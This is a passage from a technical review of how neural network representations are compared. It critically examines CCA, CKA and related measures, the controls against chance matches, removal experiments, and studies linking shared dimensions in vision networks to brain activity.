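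The same paper tests how well the measures match layers between networks. It trains ten networks of the same design from different seeds on CIFAR-10, then uses each measure to find the layer in one network that is most similar to a given layer in another. The correct match is the layer at the same depth, which a random guess among the nine layers would pick about 11% of the time. Linear CKA is right 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, projection weighting 11.1%, the mean squared canonical correlation 10.6% and the mean canonical correlation 1.4%.

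Chance agreement probably explains part of CCA's failure. The layers of these networks differ in width, and for unrelated layers the mean squared canonical correlation is about the width of the wider layer divided by the number of inputs. A wide layer would therefore tend to score as the best match regardless of what it computes. A second experiment used translation models whose layers all have the same width, and there every measure did far better than guessing. The mean canonical correlation identified the right layer 85% to 95% of the time, and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in the layer the activations came from. The translation models also differ from the image classifiers in design and task, so equal width may not be the only reason CCA did better on them.

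Unrelated layers also have a CKA above zero by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this chance value grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. For two unrelated layers of 512 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, 2,000 inputs give a CKA of about 0.20. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 144 chance scores is well above the average. Gröger and colleagues argue that these two effects account for much of the reported convergence between larger models.

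### Testing the measures against behaviour

Matching layers by depth relies on an intuition about which layers should be similar. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) wanted a measure that responds to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to other changes. They compared CKA, projection weighting and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

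The first test checked whether the seed affects the measures, using pairs of BERT language models trained from different seeds. According to projection weighting, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model, so the seed affected this measure more than the layer did. CKA did better, placing layer 7 of one model closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. Procrustes fell between the two and could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

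CKA did worst when Ding and colleagues deleted information from BERT's last layer. They removed the layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and trained a simple classifier on what was left to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted the damage as detected once a measure's distance from the intact layer exceeded its usual distance between networks trained from different seeds. Projection weighting detected the damage after about 55% of the components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Procrustes detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was down to 70%. CKA detected it only at 97%, when accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

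Both failures follow from how the measures weight directions. CKA depends mostly on the largest components, so it doesn't detect the loss of smaller ones that the classifier uses. Ding and colleagues suggest that CCA puts too much weight on minor components, which tend to be preserved across layers of the same network but vary randomly with the seed.

They then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with rank correlations. For each set of models, they took the most accurate one as a reference and checked whether models at a greater measured distance from it also differed more from it in accuracy. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the models by distance and by difference in accuracy gives the same order.

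| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Judging sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Judging sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the final training phase | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training phases | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds of both training phases | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

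The 100 models in the third row performed similarly on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on pairs designed to mislead them ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Projection weighting tracked those differences best, so some of its sensitivity to the seed, which had looked like a fault in the first test, reflected real differences between the models. No measure does well in the last two rows, and none did well on image classifiers tested on corrupted photos.

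If researchers choose a measure because it rates networks from different seeds as similar, a high score from that measure is weak evidence that such networks are similar. Testing the measure against the networks' behaviour avoids this circularity, but these tests apply to whole layers, so a measure could pass all of them and still mislead about a particular direction.

### Agreement that comes from the inputs

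Two networks can also agree because some of the inputs resemble each other. Two photos of a blue sky have similar pixels, so they will probably produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, including an untrained one with random weights. This kind of agreement doesn't come from having a small sample, so using more inputs doesn't remove it.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect on the first layer of an image classifier in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They created two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. CKA was 0.99 between the random networks, but only 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on CIFAR-10. They then took each network's table of similarities between images and subtracted the part that was linearly predictable from the similarities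 between the raw pixels. This correction lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72. The demonstration used only 20 images, so small-sample inflation may have contributed to the original scores.

In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet. They counted how many of the 50 resembled the ImageNet network significantly more than random networks resembled each other. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 did when similarity was measured with corrected CKA. With uncorrected CKA, none did when the random networks were made by adding noise to the weights, and 28% did when they were made by shuffling the weights. From the fifth block on, almost none did even with corrected CKA. The deeper layers may differ because the two data sets contain different classes of images, or the influence of the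 pixels may be too entangled there for a linear correction to remove.

The same problem affects CCA. If the first layers of two untrained networks take random weighted sums of the pixels, average brightness may well be predictable from either one. CCA would then count it as a shared direction, although neither network learned it. Subtracting everything the pixels predict would remove too much, because a network may also learn to keep or amplify something that was already easy to read from the pixels. Comparing the agreement before and after training is a better way to tell which features networks consistently learn.

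### Controls for a claim of sharing

The simplest protection against chance matches is to fit the CCA weights on one set of inputs and use them to compute the correlations on another. For unrelated layers of 512 neurons fitted on 2,000 inputs, the top correlation should drop from about 0.87 to about zero, give or take 0.02 if there are 2,000 new inputs. Positions from the same image, or words from the same sentence, must stay on the same side of the split, or the two sets will not be independent. The held-out correlation tends to be too low for a direction that is really shared, because noise in the first set distorts the fitted weights. For the top pair, the true correlation therefore usually lies between the held-out correlation and the one from the first set.

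Shuffling shows what score to expect if the networks are unrelated. One keeps A's activations as they are, randomly reassigns B's activations to different inputs, and repeats the whole analysis. This preserves the width of each layer and the distribution of its activations, and destroys only the correspondence between inputs. Gröger and colleagues compute a p-value from *K* such shuffles as

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (*K* + 1),

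so 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001. They also turn the score into one that is zero below a threshold set by the shuffles and still reaches 1 for perfect agreement. If a study reports the best of 144 pairs of layers, each shuffle must also search all 144 and keep the best. As with the split, activations from the same image have to move together.

The shuffle test is easy to pass, since two networks that both respond to brightness will do so. A claim about learning also requires comparing untrained networks of the same design with each other on the same inputs, because only agreement above that baseline can be credited to training. Shuffled and noisy weights gave very different baselines in Cui and colleagues' experiment, so the natural choice is the random weights from which training starts.

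Finally, a score should be compared with a ceiling, which is the score between runs trained on the same data with different seeds. Suppose networks trained on two different data sets have a held-out correlation of 0.80. Changing the data made almost no difference if the ceiling is 0.82, but a large difference if it is 0.98. Ding and colleagues used the distance between seeds this way to judge whether deleting components had a detectable effect. Estimating the ceiling requires several runs, because a single pair doesn't show how much it varies. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so treating the 45 scores as independent would make the ceiling look more certain than it is.

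## Whether networks depend on their shared directions

Even a correlation that passes all these controls shows only that two networks contain the same direction. In the stairway example, the blend of temperature and humidity recurred perfectly but did not affect any answer. To find out which directions a network depends on, researchers alter its activations and measure how its output changes.

### Keeping only the shared directions

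Raghu and colleagues ran this kind of test on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They used SVCCA to match the directions in one layer of both networks. They then restricted the layer to its top *k* directions by replacing each neuron's activations with the best prediction of them from those directions, which removes everything the directions can't predict. They did not retrain the later layers.

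In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Accuracy also rose quickly with the first few directions in a pooling layer of 4,096 neurons and a later layer of 256. In the small networks that compute four functions of a single number, 30 of 200 directions reproduced the output almost exactly.

For comparison, Raghu and colleagues kept *k* random neurons, or the *k* neurons with the highest activations. Both methods needed far more than 25 neurons to reach the same accuracy. But if a layer spreads its information over many neurons, almost any sensible choice of weighted sums of all 512 should do better than the same number of single neurons.

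The information seems to be spread across neurons. In a second test, Raghu and colleagues restricted the 512-neuron layer to its top directions, then further to the neurons that mattered most for those directions. Even with 100 neurons, the network was less accurate than with the top 20 directions alone. They concluded that each of these directions involves at least five neurons on average.

The compression experiment by Raghu and colleagues suggests that a network's own logits, the scores from which it picks a class, are a better guide to which directions it needs than a match with another network. They chose *k* directions in a layer by matching the layer either to a second network or to the logits. They then replaced *Wx* with (*WP*ᵀ)(*Px*), where *x* is the layer's activations, *W* is the weights that act on them, and *P* is a matrix that projects *x* onto the chosen directions. This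 reduces the number of weights and the computation to roughly *k*/*n* of the original, where *n* is the number of neurons. Matching to the logits worked better and let them shrink each of the last five layers to 35% of its size with hardly any loss of accuracy.

### Directions that settle early

If 25 directions are enough, the other 487 may be noise. Morcos and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from correlations that kept changing after performance had levelled off, in both image classifiers and recurrent language models. They then compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and selected the 100 canonical directions with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest.

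The 100 directions that settled early stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled kept changing, and the layer soon contained little that correlated with them. Morcos and colleagues inferred that a network has learned what is critical for its task by midway through training, and that the noise approaches its final values only towards the end.

Sorting the directions by their correlation with the halfway state guaranteed some of this contrast, because the two groups had to differ at that point. The first group's stability afterwards is informative because the sorting did not guarantee it.

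This experiment follows one network through training and never compares seeds, so it doesn't show whether the stable directions are also the shared ones. Morcos and colleagues also didn't delete the stable or unstable directions to measure the effect on accuracy. A direction could settle early because it reflects something simple in the inputs, such as brightness, that the classifier doesn't need. Another could drift throughout training while the later layers keep adjusting to it, and deleting it at the end would still lower accuracy.

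### Shared directions against principal components

The 2017 experiment left out an important baseline, the top 25 principal components of the same network, which can be found without a second network. If they had preserved accuracy equally well, the result could have been due to the shared directions having high variance, not to their being shared. SVCCA's variance cutoff makes these two explanations even harder to separate.

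In *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features*, Moreau, Vassilev and Chen (2021) repeated the experiment with this baseline in the last hidden layer before the class scores. One of their networks was a 56-layer image classifier with 64 neurons in that layer, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The others had 128 neurons there and used smartphone sensors to recognise eight modes of transport, such as walking, cycling and taking a train. The principal components reached full accuracy when there were as many of them as classes, and the same number of canonical directions came very close, so in this layer choosing directions by how strongly the networks shared them worked no better than choosing them by variance.

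One would expect this so close to the output. Each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so the layer contains one direction per class, and together these directions determine the answer. Two accurate networks produce similar scores, so CCA finds the class directions first. Moreau and colleagues cite Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found that these directions also have the highest variance. The shared directions, the high-variance directions and the directions that matter for the task are therefore nearly the same in this layer, and a projection experiment can't separate their effects. Moreau and colleagues didn't study earlier layers, such as the 512-neuron layer in the 2017 experiment, which has another fully connected layer between it and the output.

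They did find that networks share the class directions even when their inputs differ. When they matched two networks trained on different sensors, such as an accelerometer and a magnetometer, keeping only eight directions lowered performance by just a few points. Neither network had received the other's data, but both had learned the same eight classes.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* similarly reports that, in several layers of CIFAR-10 networks, the shared directions were those with the most variance. It multiplies each principal component of network A by network B's table of similarities between images. This changes only the component's length if it is also a principal component of B, and usually rotates it otherwise. Only the largest components kept roughly the same direction, and there were far fewer of them than neurons. The last hidden layer had 64 neurons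 but only about 10 such components, again the number of classes.

This test can miss small shared directions. In the earlier example with two neurons per network, B contains *s* exactly, but its neurons are *s* + 2*m* and *m*. Multiplying *s* by B's similarity table gives a multiple of *s* + 2*m*, whose cosine with *s* is only 0.45. The result is therefore good evidence that the large components agree, but weak evidence that the small ones don't.

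### A comparison on vision transformers

In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos compared CCA with principal components more broadly. They used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, in four sizes: tiny (ViT-T), small (ViT-S), base (ViT-B) and large (ViT-L). Their final representations have 192, 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions respectively. For each pair of models, the researchers used CCA to reduce the larger model's representation to the dimension of the smaller one. They then trained a new linear classifier on the result, using a tenth of ImageNet's training images, and did the same with an equal number of principal components.

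CCA gave higher accuracy than principal components in four of the six pairs, by up to 4.7 percentage points. Both exceptions involved ViT-L, where CCA reached 79.3% against 79.4% for principal components at 384 dimensions, and 76.3% against 78.1% at 192. Lewis and colleagues conclude that agreement between models is a better guide to useful directions than variance within one model.

However, the gains were even larger when CCA removed nothing. ViT-T has the fewest dimensions of the four, so matching it with a larger model keeps all 192. Its accuracy nevertheless rose from 34.2% to about 44.7%. Lewis and colleagues describe this as distilling structure from the larger model into the smaller one. The mathematics suggests a simpler explanation. In the notation used earlier, CCA turns an activation vector *x* with mean μ into

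*x*′ = *U*ᵀ*F*(*x* − μ),

where *F* whitens the layer and *U*ᵀ rotates it. When CCA keeps every dimension, this map is invertible. A classifier with weights *W* on the centred activations gives exactly the same scores as one with weights *WF*⁻¹*U* on *x*′. CCA therefore can't have added any information that a linear classifier could read.

Whitening can still make the classifier easier to train, because it gives all directions the same variance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* explains for the linear case that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, learns first along the directions with the highest variance. Lewis and colleagues trained for a fixed 100 passes through the data, which may have been too few to learn much from the low-variance directions without whitening.

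If the whitening explanation is right, the choice of partner model should make no difference, because the partner affects only the rotation *U*, and rotating the inputs doesn't change how well gradient descent learns. With ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L as partners, ViT-T reached 44.7%, 44.8% and 44.8%. With another ViT-T, pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet but not fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes used here, it reached 45.0%. ViT-S reached 68.4% with each of its three full-dimension partners, and ViT-B reached 74.7% with each of its two.

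The same reasoning applies to a claim about transfer. A ViT-T without that fine-tuning improved from 29.0% to 41.6% when paired with a model that had it, and Lewis and colleagues take this as evidence that CCA passed on what the partner had learned. Whitening alone might have produced most of the improvement, but they report no test of this.

The principal components probably weren't whitened, which is crucial for the comparison. The paper includes whitening in its definition of the CCA projection but doesn't mention it for principal components. Its results on a different ViT-B, with 512 dimensions, also suggest that they weren't whitened. Both methods kept all 512 dimensions there, so whitened principal components would have differed from the CCA output only by a rotation, and accuracy should have been equal. It was 59.5% for principal components and 62.4% for CCA.

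CCA's advantage in the six pairs may therefore come from whitening rather than from choosing better directions. The table compares each reduced representation with the same model at full size. The whitened full-size figures come from the runs in which CCA kept every dimension.

| Model and reduction | Full size, unwhitened | Principal components | Full size, whitened | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
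| ViT-S, 384 to 192 | 63.3% | 61.9% | 68.4% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B, 768 to 384 | 68.6% | 68.4% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| ViT-B, 768 to 192 | 68.6% | 65.8% | 74.7% | 69.9% |
| ViT-L, 1,024 to 768 | 79.6% | 79.8% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| ViT-L, 1,024 to 384 | 79.6% | 79.4% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| ViT-L, 1,024 to 192 | 79.6% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 76.3% |

In every row, CCA falls further below its own full-size score than principal components do below theirs. This doesn't prove that high-variance directions are the better choice, because a classifier trained on unwhitened activations may have made little use of the low-variance directions and would then lose little without them. A fair comparison would whiten the principal components as well.

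Whitening can also reduce accuracy. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs with very uneven class sizes, the 512-dimension ViT-B's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 55.2% with CCA but rose to 91.6% with principal components. Lewis and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven classes, which can distort the estimated covariances. Consistent with this, accuracy fell steadily as they made the training classes more unequal. Whitening also magnifies any noise in directions with little variance, which may have contributed to the drop.

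All these accuracies come from newly trained classifiers. They measure how easily a classifier can learn from the selected directions, and give little evidence of whether the original model depends on those directions.

### Removing the shared directions

The projection experiments test whether shared directions are sufficient, meaning that the network still works when it has only those directions. They don't test whether shared directions are necessary, meaning that the network fails without them. Suppose a network answers "cat" whenever either of two neurons is active, one that responds to a cat's ears and one that responds to its whiskers. For photos that show both, the ears neuron is sufficient. But it isn't necessary, because the network still recognises the cat by its whiskers if we set the ears neuron to zero.

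Moreau and colleagues partly tested whether a network needs its shared directions by keeping only the canonical directions with the lowest correlations. Even when they kept half of all the directions, the original classification layer performed as badly as it could. A retrained classification layer did better, but still much worse than with random directions. The network therefore needs the more strongly shared half of its directions in the last hidden layer. This is unsurprising, since that half includes the class directions, which also have the highest variance.

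For language models, the closest experiment concerns single neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another copy was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation with a randomly mixed version of that copy's layer. About 5.7% of neurons qualified at the last point in training they examined. Setting these neurons to zero raised the model's prediction error much more than doing the same to non-universal neurons, especially in the first layer.

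This supports a link between recurrence and dependence, but the comparison has weaknesses. Nandan and colleagues describe the second group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. A language model would be very unlikely to hardly change after losing that many, so the group may have been smaller in practice. They also don't describe matching the groups by variance. Finally, setting a neuron to zero removes its average activation as well as its variation, so zeroing a neuron that is nearly always active could do a lot of damage even if its variation carries no information.

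The missing test would remove the shared subspace from network A and, separately, an unshared subspace of equal dimension and variance, then compare the losses in accuracy. Researchers would identify both subspaces on one set of inputs and measure accuracy on another. Equal losses would suggest that a subspace's dimension and variance explain how much the network depends on it. A larger loss from removing the shared subspace would mean that sharing helps predict dependence beyond what variance predicts.

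Several studies of other questions show how to do such a removal. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), which examines how a network represents different quantities, removes only the deviations from the average activation. It leaves the classifier that reads out each quantity unchanged, and compares the damage with the damage from removing random subspaces of the same dimension.

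Keeping the later weights fixed is essential because retraining them can hide the damage from removing a direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removes directions associated with language, such as English or Chinese, from the activations of language models, and checks whether a simple classifier can still identify the language. Removing ten directions at selected layers cut the original classifier's accuracy to between 24% and 36% in three of four models, but a retrained classifier stayed above 99.7% in every setting tested. The activations still contained the information, but no longer in the form that the original classifier used.

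*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which studies models trained on two languages, points out that overlap between subspaces doesn't show that a model uses them. It therefore removes the subspace in which a model represents its answers and measures the loss of accuracy. As a control, it removes from the same model the corresponding subspace of a separately initialised one. Before using this control on shared directions, one would have to translate the second model's subspace into the first model's neurons, for instance with CCA. Otherwise, removing it might reduce accuracy no more than removing a random subspace.

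Removing one direction can also weaken another. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates this effect for two unit-length directions whose cosine is ρ. Removing one by ordinary perpendicular projection leaves the other with length √(1 − ρ²), or 0.6 if ρ is 0.8. A slanted projection can remove the first and leave the second intact, but it must amplify some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), about 1.7 in this case. Canonical directions are uncorrelated but needn't be perpendicular, so removing the shared subspace could weaken unshared directions as well.

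Matching the variance may be the hardest part. If nearly all the largest directions in a layer are shared, no unshared subspace of the same dimension will have equal variance. One could instead remove many medium-sized directions one at a time, and check whether removing the more strongly shared ones does more damage than removing others of the same variance. Smaller directions also seem worth including, since a classifier lost some accuracy when Ding and colleagues deleted only the smaller components from BERT.

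## What shared directions represent in vision networks

To learn what shared directions represent, researchers can score each dimension of a network by how well it reappears in other networks, then look for what the high-scoring dimensions have in common. Deleting a direction can show whether a network uses it, but not what it represents. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) scored principal components this way and compared them with human brain activity. Mahner and colleagues used components of image similarity and asked people what they could see in them. Both studies include networks that differ in design and task, not only in random seed.

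### Two universality scores

Chen and Bonner ran 72,128 photographs of everyday scenes through each network and computed the principal components of its layers, leaving out the final one. They kept only each filter's highest activation anywhere in the image, so their results don't depend on where a pattern appears. To score a component, they predicted its values from all the layers of another network at once, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They fitted the weights on four fifths of a separate set of 872 images and computed the correlation *r* between predicted and actual values on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five. With *m* other networks,

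universality = median(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₘ).

They did this for four groups of networks. The first has 20 image classifiers that differ only in seed, and the second has 19 ImageNet classifiers with different architectures. The third has nine networks of one architecture trained on different tasks, such as classifying objects, detecting how far an image has been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. The fourth has 20 untrained networks.

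Mahner and colleagues started from THINGS, a collection of object photographs, and used 12 photos of each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each of their 162 models, they took the layer before the output and computed the similarity of every pair of images:

*S*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the activations for the two images and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then approximated these similarities with 50 components:

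*S*ᵢⱼ ≈ *w*ᵢ₁*w*ⱼ₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*w*ⱼ₂ + … + *w*ᵢ,₅₀*w*ⱼ,₅₀,

where *w*ᵢ₁ is the weight of image *i* on the first component. No weight can be negative, so each component can only add similarity. One might make all animals similar to each other, and another all red objects.

For every pair of models, they matched the components one-to-one in the best possible way. The agreement between a component with weights *w* and its partner with weights *v* is the squared cosine,

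*s* = (*w* · *v*)² / (‖*w*‖² ‖*v*‖²).

Two lists of non-negative numbers always have some overlap, so they shuffled the images 1,000 times, computed *s* for each shuffle, and took the 95th percentile, *a*. They then rescaled the original score to (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) and set negative values to zero. A component's universality is its average rescaled score over the other 161 models.

One-to-one matching is stricter than regression. Suppose one model has a component for animals and another has separate, equally large components for mammals and birds. The animal component has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so *s* is at most 0.5, even though regression could reproduce it exactly by adding the two together. A regression-based score ranked the 8,100 components similarly (a correlation of 0.82), so the choice of method matters less in practice than this example suggests.

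### How much is shared

Most principal components had universality scores near 0 in all three groups of trained networks, and a small minority scored close to 1. This is partly because Chen and Bonner counted every component once, however little it varies, and the networks that differ only in seed have about 1,830 components each. They also used only about 700 images to fit regression weights for at least 1,830 neurons, so they probably missed some weak but real agreement.

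The similarity components had universality scores between 0.0003 and 0.54. Repeating the factorisation of a single model from a new starting point gives a median agreement of 0.84, which is a realistic upper limit for these scores. Even the most universal component reached only 64% of that limit.

Untrained networks share dimensions too. When Mahner and colleagues scored untrained versions of 79 architectures against each other, the average was 0.223, slightly above the 0.196 for trained models. The two averages come from different sets of models, so the small difference means little, but a high score clearly doesn't prove that the shared dimensions were learned. Untrained networks mostly share different dimensions from those that trained networks share. Scored against the trained models, untrained networks averaged only 0.047, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for the largest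 principal components of the raw pixels.

### Object categories and interpretability

To see what the shared principal components represent, Chen and Bonner selected the 100 most universal ones from the second-to-last layers of networks trained on different tasks. Images with similar values on these components formed clusters such as people, sports, animals and food. They then compared the similarities between images with those between the images' captions, as measured by a language model. The rank correlation was 0.37 for the 100 most universal components and 0.00 for the 100 least universal. It was 0.05 for the most universal components of untrained networks, which mainly reflect coarse gradients of brightness.

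Mahner and colleagues showed raters the 64 images with the highest weights on a component and asked whether the images shared an object or concept, a visual property such as colour, both, or neither. Raters chose "neither" for most of the least universal components but very few of the most universal. Of the most universal components, 80% involved an object or concept, alone or together with a visual property. The share of purely visual components hardly changed with universality.

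A second measure doesn't depend on raters. Category consistency is the share of a component's variance that lies between kinds of object:

η² = variance between categories / total variance.

A component's category consistency is 1 if all 12 photos of each kind of object have the same weight, and about 0.08 if the weights are random. Its rank correlation with universality was 0.63. Differences between categories made up about 78% of the variance in the most universal tenth of components and about 29% in the least universal tenth. One can compute category consistency from a single model and a list of object names, but like variance, it describes a network only after training.

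Components that were more predictable from the meanings of the category names tended to be more universal, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 for two ways of representing meaning. The evidence on visual properties is less clear. Components predictable from simple image statistics, such as contrast and colour, were no more universal than others. But when language models described the images instead, visual content did correlate with universality (0.40), though less strongly than conceptual content did (0.64).

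The link with objects is also weaker in early layers. A tenth of the way through the models, raters saw an object or concept in only 17% of components, and the correlation between universality and seeing one was 0.26, compared with 0.61 in the layer before the output. The correlation between universality and being interpretable at all varied less, from 0.46 to 0.55. Sharing is therefore linked more consistently to interpretability than to object categories, which matter mostly in later layers.

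The choice of images favours object categories. Mahner and colleagues took equal numbers of photos of many kinds of object from THINGS, so category is one of the main ways the images differ. A dimension that tracks the direction of the light may vary too little in such photos to become one of the 50 components. The ranking of models by universality stayed largely the same (0.81) on ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles, but these are still photos of everyday objects. Chen and Bonner used more complex scenes and also found clusters of related objects and activities, so the result is less likely to be specific to THINGS.

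Human raters also introduce bias. "Neither" means that they didn't recognise a common property, but networks might still share a texture that has no name. Each grid contained at most one photo of each kind of object, so if a component responded only to teapots, raters would see one teapot and 63 other things and might well call it uninterpretable. Agreement between raters was moderate, with two random halves agreeing on the majority label 57% of the time.

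Mahner and colleagues tested whether networks share anything beyond categories by scoring components on photos of a single kind of object. The scores were indistinguishable from chance, but the researchers think that 12 photos per category are too few, so the test is inconclusive.

### Similarity to brains and human judgements

Chen and Bonner also predicted each principal component's values from brain activity. Eight people had looked at the same 872 images in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow at thousands of points in the brain. A component's brain similarity is the correlation between its actual values and those predicted from a person's visual cortex, averaged across the eight people. The table shows how closely brain similarity tracks universality, before and after controlling for a component's rank by variance.

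| Networks | Components | Rank correlation of universality with brain similarity | Controlling for variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trained, different seeds | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 trained, different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 trained, different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained, different seeds | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Much of the relationship between universality and similarity to the brain comes from variance, because high-variance components tend to be higher in both. A weaker relationship remains among components of similar rank in every layer the researchers tested.

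The correlation between universality and brain similarity is strongest in the untrained networks, so it isn't by itself evidence that networks and brains learn the same things. Some components may be hard to predict from anything with so few images, which would lower both scores. Trained and untrained networks differ more in how much their most universal components resemble brain activity. At the top of the universality scale, brain similarity rises steeply in trained networks but only gently in untrained ones, where it remains much lower.

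Few components in trained networks had low universality but high brain similarity. If particular architectures or tasks caused the resemblance to the brain, many brain-like components should appear in only some networks. Chen and Bonner conclude that architecture and task play a fairly minor role in this resemblance.

They also reduced each network to its ten or five most universal components and compared the resulting similarities between images with those in the brain. In all three groups of trained networks, the match stayed about the same or improved slightly. The baseline was the full network, so this comparison, much like the projection experiment of 2017, doesn't show whether the ten largest principal components would have matched the brain as well. They might have, since universal components tend to be large, and large components mostly determine how similar two images are.

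Mahner and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole models. They averaged universality over each model's 50 components and measured how well those components predicted the activity of neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects. The correlation between average universality and prediction accuracy was 0.74. For predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, the correlation was 0.76. Within each model, the more universal half of the components predicted people's choices correctly 42% of the time and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

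Shared object categories don't fully explain these correlations. After controlling for each model's average category consistency, the correlation with average universality was still 0.76 for the macaque results and fell to 0.58 for human judgements. In untrained models, average universality barely correlated with the macaque results (0.06) but correlated with human judgements at 0.67, so the link to human judgements doesn't require learning.

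Similarity to the brain can't explain why networks share dimensions. These studies in effect treat the brain as one more network, so finding a dimension there too shows only that it recurs more widely. The images or the need to recognise objects could have produced it in both the networks and the brain.

Mahner and colleagues compared nine models before and after further training that made them judge the similarity of images more as people do. Universality rose in eight of the nine, and the average went from 0.203 to 0.258. In this training, the models imitated a teacher model that other researchers had adjusted to human judgements. No control group imitated an unadjusted teacher, so the imitation itself could have caused the rise. Ordinary models never receive human similarity judgements, so these judgements also can't explain why ordinary models share dimensions, although many of those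 models do learn from labels written by people.

### Which models share more

Mahner and colleagues compared average universality within groups of models that differ mainly in one respect. They took the models from the set of 162, but added the four networks in the last row of the table for this comparison.

| What differed | Models | Difference in average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | Not significant |
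| Type of visual task (Taskonomy) | 23 | Significant, highest for recognising objects and scenes |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 | Higher for contrastive, not significant after correction (*p* = 0.065) |
| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 | Not significant |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | Not significant |
| Training on faces, places or objects | 4 | 0.056 for faces, 0.086 for places, 0.102 and 0.106 for objects |

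Self-supervised models learn without labels. Contrastive ones are trained to tell whether two altered images come from the same photo. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor the number of weights predicted a model's universality.

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The evidence for this is reasonable for architecture, which explained an estimated 7% of the variance across 64 models. It is much weaker for captions, because with nine models even an estimated effect of 38% didn't reach significance.

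Within Taskonomy, a set of networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, the type of task accounted for an estimated 60% of the variance between networks. Recognising objects and scenes gave the most universal components, followed by 3D tasks, geometric tasks and 2D tasks such as removing noise. All the groups scored low, with averages from 0.05 to 0.12, which the researchers attribute to the narrowness of the tasks. The choice of reference models may also contribute, because at least 64 of the 162 are ImageNet classifiers, and a network trained differently has fewer similar models to match.

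The type of training images may matter too, but the four networks in the last row of the table also differed in data set size. In a preliminary analysis of networks of the same kind, Chen and Bonner found that some components recurred even across training sets as different as faces and places.

All these comparisons measure how much a model shares on average, not which of its dimensions it shares. Two architectures could have the same average universality and still share different features with the other models. Architecture could therefore influence which features recur, even though these comparisons show no effect of architecture on the average.

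### Two findings about variance

The two studies' findings on variance seem to conflict, but this may be because they cover different ranges of components. Chen and Bonner found that universal principal components tend to be the large ones, whereas Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between a similarity component's universality and how much it contributes to its model's similarities. Chen and Bonner kept every principal component, including tiny ones. Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 components per model, which leaves little room for negligible ones. Variance could therefore separate large components from negligible ones but be a poor predictor of which large components recur. Chen and Bonner's results are consistent with this explanation, because universality varied widely even among the ten largest principal components in a layer, and some of those scored as low as much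 smaller ones.

The two quantities also measure different things. A similarity component's contribution is how much worse the approximation becomes without it, so a component can vary a lot but contribute little if others overlap with it. The similarity formula also emphasises close neighbours. At the σ values the researchers typically used, two images at the median distance have a similarity of only about 0.04 to 0.14. The near-zero correlation is therefore not evidence that variance fails to predict shared directions.

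### From these dimensions to canonical directions

Neither study used canonical directions, but the scores for principal components have a simple connection to them. Suppose we predict the *i*-th principal component of network A from a layer of network B, using ordinary regression and unlimited images. The squared correlation is

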